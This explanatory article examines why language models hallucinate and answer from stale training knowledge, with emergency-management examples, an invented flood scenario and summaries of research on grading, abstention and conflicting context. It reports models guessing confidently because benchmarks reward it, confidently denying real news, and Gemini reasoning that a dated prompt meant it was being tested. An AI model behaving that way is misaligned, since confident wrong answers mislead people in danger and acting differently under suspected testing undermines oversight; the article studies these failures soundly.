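# Hallucination and context limits of language models in emergency decision support

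## What emergencies ask of a language model

Language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to a question or an instruction. During floods, wildfires, earthquakes and medical emergencies, people now ask them what is happening, who is in danger and what to do next. Tools that help with such questions are called decision support, and they range from evacuation software to the printed guide cards used by ambulance dispatchers. Anyone reading a guide card can see that it contains nothing about tonight's flood, but a language model can produce a fluent answer about the flood whether or not it has any information about it.

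### Who uses them, and for what

Emergency managers are officials who prepare a community for disasters and coordinate the agencies that respond, but mostly don't rescue people themselves. Jessica Jensen, a researcher at the research organization RAND, says in RAND's podcast *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026) that they work out behind the scenes how to divide resources and make decisions when time is short and information is uncertain.

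Writing public alerts is part of that job, and many managers do it rarely and not very well. In *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, Snair, Miller and Erwin describe a simulated ammonia leak after a train derailment, in which the county tells residents to "initiate SIP protocols" (shelter in place, or stay indoors). A chatbot can turn such a message into plain English in seconds, which explains much of its appeal.

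The news site Grist reported in October 2026 that most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, yet the experts it interviewed were certain that many managers already write messages with chatbots. "They're using their own personal accounts, or they're using free ones," said Sarah Miller, who teaches emergency management at Pierce College. Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher in Albany who trains managers to write alerts, said that trainees often show her good drafts they made in seconds with ChatGPT or Gemini. But one county manager published a hurricane graphic from a chatbot that was meteorologically wrong. This evidence is expert testimony, not a count. Jensen's anecdotal evidence, by contrast, is of managers experimenting within what their organizations allow. Both accounts may well be true of different offices.

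The best available count of emergency management agencies with access to AI is already old. Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025), based on answers collected between August 2024 and March 2025, found that 23% of local agencies in the United States had access to AI resources of any kind, 37% could not get them, and 22% did not know whether they had them. Among state agencies, 58% had access. "AI resources" covers much more than language models, and managers who used free chatbots at home may not have reported it.

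In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) found 1,179 AI products that could support the field, 53% of them for disaster response rather than preparation or recovery. More than 40% were general-purpose products not designed specifically for emergencies. When managers in a series of workshops listed what they wanted from AI, the strongest demand was for situational awareness (knowing what is going on and where), coordination and public information, according to the news site StateScoop. But most practitioners remain cautious about trusting AI, according to a Virginia Tech case study, *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which drew on other workshops with American managers and recorded worries about accuracy and overreliance.

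Call-takers and ambulance crews are another group of users. In 911 centers, AI handles non-emergency calls, helps train new staff and summarizes callers' statements for the dispatch system, according to a former dispatcher's article in Police1, *When AI sees a crisis but cannot call 911*. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) surveys experiments in which language models sort calls by urgency, assist with triage (deciding which patients need care first) and run on wearable devices that advise responders in the field.

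The public is by far the largest group, and the least is known about it. A quarter of US adults use chatbots daily and 13% get news from them, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults and found that 25% said they used chatbots to diagnose symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Neither survey measured use during disasters, but people who ask a chatbot about chest pain will presumably also ask it about smoke nearby. Official bodies have encouraged the habit. During hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, the Red Cross ran a chatbot named Clara (not necessarily a language model) that told people about shelters and financial help, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural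 Disaster*. In *LLM-Assisted Crisis Management*, Otal and Canbaz (2024) proposed an app in which a language model would direct people to shelter, food and water when 911 is overwhelmed. General chatbots such as ChatGPT cannot call or text 911, according to the Police1 column, so users still have to do that themselves.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The shelter is at Lincoln High", the token "School" gets a much higher probability than "Tuesday". The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts well how a vast collection of text continues.

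After training, a model's weights hold a great deal of information about the world. This training-time knowledge, which researchers call parametric knowledge, stops at the training cutoff, the date after which events are absent from the training data. A model with a cutoff in March has no training-time knowledge of a bridge that opened that June.

Any information newer than the model's training data must be in the context. The context is everything the model receives for one answer: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, documents and data. Its size limit is called the context window, which developers measure in tokens.

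Retrieval grounding is the usual way to get current or specialized material into a model's context. Software fetches relevant documents or data when a question is asked, and the model answers from them. Li and colleagues used this method in a simulation of emergency medical calls, with one model playing the caller and another the dispatcher. After each turn, a small classifier assigned the call to one of 32 types of complaint, or to "Lack of Information" if the caller had not yet said enough. Once the classifier had assigned a type, the software inserted the medical instructions for that complaint into the dispatcher model's prompt. Four physicians assessed 100 of these simulated calls and found that the dispatcher gave advice in 91% of them. The result is encouraging, but the problem was fairly easy because instructions for treating a bleeding patient stay the same from call to call, unlike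 the number of free beds in a shelter.

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that nothing available to it supports. Researchers call a statement that contradicts the supplied material an intrinsic hallucination, and an unsupported addition an extrinsic one. Suppose the context contains a notice that a shelter does not admit dogs. If the model writes that dogs are welcome, the hallucination is intrinsic, and anyone who compares the answer with the notice will catch it. If the model writes that the shelter has showers, and the notice has nothing about showers, the hallucination is extrinsic. Comparison then shows only that the claim is unsupported, and somebody has to phone the shelter to find out whether it is true.

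Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only a confident wrong answer should count as a hallucination, and that researchers should separate it from an answer in which the model expresses doubt, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check. When they audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, so hallucination rates from different studies often measure different things. Their stricter definition excludes the lucky guess about the showers, which is a drawback in this setting because a manager cannot tell whether a guess is correct until the family arrives. Their separation of error from doubt is still worth keeping, because in an emergency the correct response is often abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the available information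 is insufficient.

### Why emergencies are a hard case

Much of what a model learned in training stays useful in a disaster, such as the fact that driving through floodwater is dangerous. But immediate decisions depend on facts about a particular road or building that are only hours or minutes old, and in many cases nobody knows them yet because no one has gone to look. The number of such facts also grows quickly. Glen Woodbury, Jensen's colleague on the RAND podcast, gives the example of a wildfire that becomes an evacuation, public health, housing and utility problem all at once, while the emergency office receives large numbers of reports, images and requests.

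The reports also disagree. Li and colleagues' simulated callers include several people who phone about the same incident with conflicting accounts. Officials contradict each other too, as in 2016, when Grist recounts that neighboring California counties issued a "voluntary" and a "mandatory" evacuation for the same wildfire. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the emergency managers' association in the United States, told Daftari (2026), in *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response*, that organizations often work in silos and so never form a complete picture of an incident. A model that receives only one agency's messages will lack the information that agency is missing.

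Someone also has to check what the model writes, and many agencies have few people to do it. Argonne National Laboratory found that more than half of local emergency management agencies have one permanent full-time employee or none, and many directors also hold another job. Rob Dale, who runs the emergency department of Ingham County, Michigan, described to Grist a manager who has sent one alert in a lifetime and now faces an approaching chemical plume, with the phone ringing and the radio blaring. Dale argued that AI would probably write a better alert, and he may be right, but that manager is badly placed to notice a wrong street name in it. In Sutton's demonstration for Grist, a model rewrote a real flood alert from New Mexico and left blanks for the location and the evacuation area, which at least made clear what a human still had to supply. Most of the products that Jensen and colleagues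 catalogued also need continuous internet access, which disasters tend to interrupt.

False reassurance and false alarms both do harm. False reassurance is an answer implying that there is no warning or danger while an official warning is active, and a false alarm is an answer that raises concern when no warning is active. Making a system err on the side of caution can leave people less willing to act on later warnings. In Montecito, California, a heavy rainstorm a few weeks after the 2017 Thomas Fire set off a mudslide that killed 23 people. No AI was involved. According to Grist, Santa Barbara County gave residents of the voluntary evacuation zone too weak a message, telling them to stay alert and be ready to go when most of them should have left at once. But some residents were also unwilling to evacuate for the second time in a month, and Sutton calls this loss of attention "warning fatigue".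 If warnings about a real fire can have that effect, a chatbot that warns of flooding every time it rains probably will too.

### A flood in an invented county

In this invented example, Alder County has 40,000 residents and an emergency office with one full-time director and two volunteers. One October evening, Mill Creek floods. The emergency staff use a language model as an assistant, pasting messages from deputies and shelter workers into its chat window as they arrive. At 9:10 p.m., the staff ask it which roads are open, which shelter has room and whom to evacuate.

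According to the messages in the chat window, deputies have closed Route 9 at the creek, and nobody has reported on Quarry Road. The fairgrounds shelter had 60 free places at 7:30 but was reported full at 8:10. A church on Hill Road opened at 8:15 with room for 40. A correct answer would therefore name the church as the shelter and give Quarry Road's condition as unknown.

Suppose the assistant says the Riverside Community Center on Oak Street is "open, with cots available", but Alder County has no such building. This is pure hallucination, because no message or plan has ever mentioned the center. The assistant
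 produced a name that is typical of shelters.

Suppose instead that the assistant names Eastside Middle School. The school exists, and it was the county's main shelter in last year's emergency plan, which was posted online and included in the model's training data. This summer, after the training cutoff, the county dropped the school because its access road floods. The assistant has relied on information from its training that used to be correct.

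Or the model may answer that the fairgrounds has 60 free places. That number is in the chat window, in a real message the right person sent this evening, but it is an hour out of date because the 8:10 message replaced it. A stale value is a report that was correct when made but has since been replaced by a newer one. The model had the current figure in its context and used the older one.

All three answers are false, and a broad enough definition of hallucination would cover them all. They are still worth distinguishing because a check that catches one can miss another. A volunteer who looks up the Riverside Community Center on a map will find nothing and grow suspicious. The same volunteer will find Eastside Middle School exactly where the assistant said it was, and only the current plan will show that it is no longer a shelter. Asking the assistant for its source for the 60 places makes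 the error more convincing, because it can quote the 7:30 message word for word. The volunteer can catch this error only by comparing the time on that message with the time on the later one.

Deciding whom to evacuate depends on all of this information. The families on Mill Lane have two ways out, but deputies have closed Route 9 and Quarry Road may be under water. If an assistant assumes Quarry Road is open because it has no report on it, and treats a 7:30 message as the current state of the fairgrounds, it will produce a coherent evacuation plan that sends the families down an unchecked road to a full shelter.

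## Why language models invent plausible details

Of the three wrong answers in Alder County, only the Riverside Community Center was made up. Chatbots readily invent facts, even when the user lets them decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

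Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech. Their explanation covers two stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and this alone produces some false statements even if every text in the collection is true. In later training, developers try to remove them, but they judge their models by tests on which guessing scores better than admitting ignorance.

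### Telling true statements from false ones

Pretraining produces a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. The central idea of the proof is that a base model that wrote only true statements could also be used to recognize them. If true statements of some type are hard to recognize, a base model must also make errors when writing them.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues define a sorting task called Is-It-Valid. Imagine a pile of plausible statements. Half are true statements from the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. A classifier has to label each statement as valid or as an error. Any base model can serve as the classifier, because it already gives every statement a probability. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem then reads:

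err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a statement the model writes is false.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the pile that the model labels wrongly when it acts as the classifier. Tossing a coin would give 1/2.
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid and false plausible statements. A person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so for facts like this the ratio is tiny.
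- **δ** (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the statements with a probability above the threshold. δ is the gap between how often the model writes statements from this group and how often they occur in real text.

The proof adds up the two mistakes a classifier can make, accepting false statements and rejecting true ones. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the classifier accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes each accepted false statement more than twice as often as it occurs in the pile. For the second mistake, suppose the rejected true statements account for 10% of real text, and so for 5% of the pile. A calibrated model must then produce low-probability statements about 10% of the time. At most |V| of those statements are true, each with a probability of 1/|E| or less, so together they account for very little of the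 output, at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the low-probability statements must be false.

The theorem applies, for example, when a model has to name a person's birthday that its training text never mentions. Birthdays follow no useful pattern, so the best the model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so as a classifier it labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test cases, so err_iiv is 1/2. With δ at zero, the theorem puts the error rate at 1 − 1/364 or more, which is 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, also 99.7%, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

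Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn from other words, so err_iiv is close to zero and the theorem predicts no errors. This is why a model can describe a building that doesn't exist and still spell every word correctly.

The argument depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave its high-probability statements too much weight overall, scaling them down would improve its predictions, so training would do that. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster whose average predicted chance of rain should match how often it rains. They also reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, in which the model is well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training. The theorem therefore applies more directly to base models than to the products people use.

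### Facts that appear once, and facts that never appear

Training text repeats some facts far more often than others. Einstein's birthday appears in thousands of places, while a retired plumber's may appear only in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues use the term "singleton" for a fact that appears exactly once, and define the singleton rate as the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples.

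Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone whose birthday comes up nowhere else. The singleton rate is then 20%. Alan Turing worked out that this rate estimates the share of new statements that will be about people who haven't come up at all, which here is roughly 200 of the next 1,000. The model has no information about those people's birthdays, so a calibrated base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The singletons help estimate how much is missing from the training text, but they need not be the errors themselves, since a model may well memorize a birthday that appeared only once, in an obituary.

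The 20% minimum omits correction terms that the full theorem subtracts. These terms shrink as the training data grows. They lower the minimum to about 18% with 100 million examples and to about 8% with one million, in both cases before subtracting δ. The theorem also assumes that the training text is entirely true. Real training text contains errors, so real rates should be higher.

The *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives town meeting notes as a likely source of singletons, which are facts that appear only once in the training data. Much of what a local emergency office needs to know, such as the capacity of a church hall or which school has a generator, is in documents like these. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but that doesn't show how accurately they will answer questions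 about which schools in Alder County have generators.

No training data could have included tonight's shelter address, because the church on Hill Road opened at 8:15 p.m., after any possible training cutoff. If someone asks for the address and the context contains nothing about it, the model can rely only on how sentences about shelters usually continue. They usually name a school or a community center on a street with a common name. Suppose 30 buildings in the county could plausibly serve as a shelter and one is open. A blind guess would be wrong 29 times out of 30. These patterns improve the odds a little, because schools become shelters more often than most other buildings do, but they also make wrong answers easier to believe. Training text probably also contains few sentences in which the writer admits not knowing where a shelter is, since people who don't know seldom write about it.

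When the 8:15 message is in the context, however, the model can copy the address, and copying is a pattern it learns well. Errors still occur, but the birthday argument doesn't explain them.

The singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, doesn't explain every invented fact. Researchers list their publications on web pages, in CVs and in reference lists, so the rate for book and article titles should be low, yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The singleton rate doesn't explain errors in counting letters either. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, because it receives text as tokens rather than letters. A related model that spells the word out before answering gets it right.

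In October 2026, a county manager in Alabama published a faulty hurricane graphic made with a chatbot. Hurricane Isaias had come ashore on the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, and the manager had asked the chatbot to help get local officials and residents to focus on the risk to their county. The graphic showed where the storm might hit the coast with a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind. A meteorologist then called Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, about the error. "It did what he wanted it to do, but it was not meteorologically accurate," Myers told Grist. The account is second-hand, but the request suggests how the error could arise. A chatbot can draw a map of dangerous winds without a wind forecast, and the map has to put the winds somewhere. A written answer can include a statement of what is unknown.

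### Grading that rewards a guess

Before releasing a base model to the public as a chatbot, developers train it further, partly to reduce hallucination. This post-training works to a degree, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it would work better if the industry's main tests didn't encourage hallucination.

Most language model benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that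 contained a hallucination.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row of the table is calculated from those results.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Score if each wrong answer costs a point | −51 | −4 |

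o4-mini ranks above the other model on a leaderboard that measures accuracy, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Anyone who had to act on the answers would prefer the other model.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the test-taker the penalty, an old remedy that some school exams use. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proper penalty depends on the use. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, but they point out that an invented capacity limit for an elevator could do a lot. So could an invented capacity for a shelter, or a guess that no flood warning is active.

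In the *Nature* version, they tested how grading affects the case for a safer model. They gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to each of four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). They then added a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, and Grok 4's from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for errors, however, the same answers scored higher with the safeguard than without it. GPT-5, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question.

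The researchers also tried stating the penalty in the question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too little. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four models without the safeguard had negative scores, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

This argument seems logically sound to me, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in released models comes from grading.

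To settle that, someone would have to train the same model under each grading scheme and compare the results. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a case for tests that leave the penalty for a wrong answer unstated, because real users, such as a resident asking where the shelter is, almost never specify one.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

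Some researchers argue that better training or grading cannot eliminate hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers several proofs that every language model must hallucinate.

One proof uses diagonalization. It lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the "true" answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. Another proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that any language model will be wrong about infinitely many programs.

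Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It could use a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, use a calculator for sums, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would not be very useful.

The reply succeeds because neither proof counts abstention as an acceptable answer. In the halting proof, the model may answer only 0 or 1, so it cannot decline. In the diagonal proof, "I don't know" counts as wrong because the "true" answer is always something else. Mohsin and colleagues do consider refusal, but they treat it as a different kind of failure, incompleteness. They prove that no model can answer every question correctly. That is a real limit, but an emergency manager can live with it, since human dispatchers can't answer every question either.

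The theorem about base models is compatible with this. A system that abstains whenever it lacks the answer avoids errors by having a large δ, since its output no longer resembles ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Abstaining at the right moments is still hard, because a model that abstains too often is no help in a flood, but abstaining too rarely leads it to invent details such as community centers.

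### An abstention signal that comes too late

A model can abstain at the right moments only if its internal calculations separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this separation in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (weights). They compared answerable questions with questions that have no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document missing. The passages without the answer resemble the Alder County chat window, in which no message gave the condition of Quarry Road.

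Before a model writes the first token of its answer, it scores every token in its vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Don't know" or "Unsure", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other tokens. They call the difference the commit-abstain margin. If it is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. In one example, a 4-billion-parameter model had a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question, which made its top answering token about 26 times as probable as its top abstaining token. The margin's sign matched whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

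In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was lower for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time. So the models contain information about which questions they can't answer. Even so, they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues looked at how the margin builds up. These models process text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains small components that add their output to a running total. Some components push the margin up, towards an answer, and others push it down. The researchers fitted each component with an adjustable valve and trained the valves to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions, while also applying pressure to open or close them all. The components that mattered were those whose valves resisted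 this pressure. They were typically about 5% of the total, and the researchers call them the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

In this circuit, the components that favor answering are concentrated in earlier layers. Even when the model ended up abstaining, the running total favored answering through the first 80% of the layers and only then fell sharply. When the model wrongly answered, the late shift towards abstention was too weak to cancel the earlier buildup towards answering.

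The researchers tested this by amplifying the components. Multiplying the output of the answering components by ten almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components, even by a factor of 1,000, left unsupported answers well above zero. Amplifying the abstaining components more moderately cut unsupported answers from about 30% to 20%, but raised unnecessary abstentions from 32% to about 42%.

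A small separate program that read the circuit's components individually, instead of their sum, chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the margin alone. It also cut unnecessary abstentions to 13%. This supports the view that much of the needed information is already inside the model but is lost before the model produces its answer.

These models are small, so the 27% is not an estimate of the rate for the much larger systems behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers also tested their program on two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, where it gained about six points, but those are still modest in size. The study also covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't address errors such as naming the wrong hospital when the right one is in the model's training data.

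### How often current models guess

For the large commercial models, outside testers have to rely on the answers themselves. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a company that compares AI models, sorts answers into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. The company defines its hallucination rate as follows:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

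The rate is the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly for which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance.

By this measure, current models differ widely. In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, and its Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. That 51% is a share of the questions Astra didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 51%, it gives about 20 wrong answers, and the remaining 20 are partly correct or blank.

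Hallucination rates have also changed quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of 40 models but a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra's 51% was down from the 92% that Artificial Analysis had measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The testers revised their questions in October, so figures from before and after are not strictly comparable. But the fall from 88% to 4% among Google's models is too large for the revision to explain, and it is strong evidence that guessing is not unavoidable for language models.

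Developers' own hallucination rates can differ widely from those measured by others. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the rate for GPT-6 Astra at 4.2%, and briefly at 2%. Artificial Analysis put it at 51%. Such a gap can arise without an error on either side. If a model answers 95 of 100 easy questions correctly, gets three wrong and leaves two blank, its error rate is 3% of all questions but 60% of those it didn't get right. Anyone comparing products needs to know which questions the developer asked and which total it divided the errors by.

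A model with a lower hallucination rate can also give fewer correct answers. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, had the highest accuracy on the revised test, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. The same arithmetic for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a net score of 54, gives about 59% correct and fewer than 5% wrong. Over 100 questions, Fable 5.1 would give about nine more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Emergency management is not one of the test's subject areas, and the test's questions have settled answers, unlike a question about tonight's road conditions. But for an office with only one director and two volunteers to check everything, the 17 extra wrong answers would outweigh the nine extra correct ones.

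## Why models answer from old training knowledge

When the assistant in Alder County named Eastside Middle School as a shelter, it was repeating last year's emergency plan rather than guessing. Penalizing guesses would not prevent this error, because the model's weights contain good evidence for the answer and no sign that it is out of date.

### What a model can know after its cutoff

Published training cutoffs are approximate. Developers publish the date to tell users when answers become unreliable, and a model's knowledge can extend a few months past it, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Some developers publish no date, but outsiders can estimate one by asking the model about news events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the press reported the events, and estimates the cutoff from when a model's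 accuracy changes sharply.

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could judge some claims made after their training cutoff because the claims concerned older facts or followed from several of them. For example, a model can reject a new post telling residents that boiling makes floodwater safe to drink after fuel has leaked into it, because the relevant chemistry was known before the cutoff.

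Changed facts are much harder for a model to work out. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, such as a company's chief executive or a footballer's club. Without a web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered only 24 of 103 questions about them.

Models' answers seldom mention their training cutoff. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, answers acknowledged it less than 30% of the time on average. When asked about breaking news, many models produced text that had the tone and structure of a news report but the wrong facts.

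Even the verb tense a model uses reflects its training cutoff. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the words "In 1960 there" with many different years in place of 1960, and recorded whether the next word was in the past tense ("was") or the present or future ("is", "will"). In 13 base models, the first year that favored the present or future fell, on average, within about ten months of the training cutoff. When the prompt stated a different current year, models changed their answer to what year it was in 94.6% of trials, but they switched tenses at the stated year in only 1.7%. The experiment doesn't show how much this affects answers about shelters, but it suggests that a date in the prompt won't bring everything in a model up to date.

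### Denying an event that has just happened

On January 3, 2026, United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the capture. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search product, replied that reports of the capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

Wired attributed the errors to the training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames the software that decides when to search. Searching takes time and money, so chatbots don't do it for every question.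 Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so may have used less computation on it.

The two explanations are compatible. The model had no information about the raid because of its training cutoff, and the software's decision kept it from getting any.

Neither explains why the answers were so confident, when "I have no record of this" would have been accurate. One plausible reason is that most claims of this kind are false. Training text contains many debunked rumors about captured or dead leaders, so if nothing in the weights or the context confirms the event, a denial is a likely continuation. The same problem applies to disasters. On an ordinary evening, a message that a dam has failed is probably a mistake or a hoax. A model that has learned this pattern may also dismiss a true report of a dam failure or a tsunami, giving people dangerous false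 reassurance.

Models sometimes doubt recent news even after finding it through a search. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, a user describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model answered correctly, but its written reasoning described the 2026 news reports it had found as satire or an alternate reality. In another case, the model reasoned that the date in the prompt was a sign that the situation was a test. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, describes the model treating a nonfiction newsletter about 2025 as fiction. A likely cause is that any training text about a date after the cutoff was written before that date, so it must be a forecast, a plan or a story. These are users' anecdotes, and the February post reports that the final answers were nearly always reasonable.

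A chatbot can also mistake a new event for an old one. On February 28, 2026, video of an attack on a school in Iran spread on X, where a user asked the chatbot Grok to identify it. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) reports that Grok said the video showed the aftermath of a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, and also gave two other conflicting identifications. Similarly, a resident who uploads a picture of tonight's flood could get an answer about last year's.

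### When a document contradicts the training data

Experiments have given opposite results on whether models use new information put into their context to correct what they learned in training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues showed models fluent passages that supported a wrong answer, and the models gave that answer about 96% of the time.

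Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that experiments like these get different results because they put models in different situations. The study used 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. For each question, Jeripity Venkata wrote a sentence with a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. The study tested five models in three situations, with 9,970 calls in all.

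In the first situation, the model received only the false sentence and the question. In the second, it first answered the question from its training, then received the false sentence with a note that a new source disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the model received instructions either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

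| | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. For Claude and GPT-5.5, changing only the instructions changed the rate of false answers by more than 90 percentage points.

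How well known a fact was also mattered, mainly after a model had given its own answer. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. In that case, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer for 95% of the least-known third and 71% of the best-known third. Claude's figures were almost the same as GPT-5.5's, while Gemini's barely differed between the two groups. A model's earlier answer reduced adoption of the false one only when it was a real turn in the conversation. When a single message told GPT-5.5 what it had said before, it still adopted the false answer 98% of the time.

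The 2021 and 2024 experiments both fit the first situation, in which the model receives one document and the question. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between their results to the quality of the documents. If someone swaps a name in a passage about a film director, the rest of the passage still describes the original director, and a model can detect the mismatch. A passage written from scratch around the wrong name has no such mismatch. But when Xie and colleagues instead supplied several conflicting passages, models tended to answer from the one that agreed with their training, which fits the second situation.

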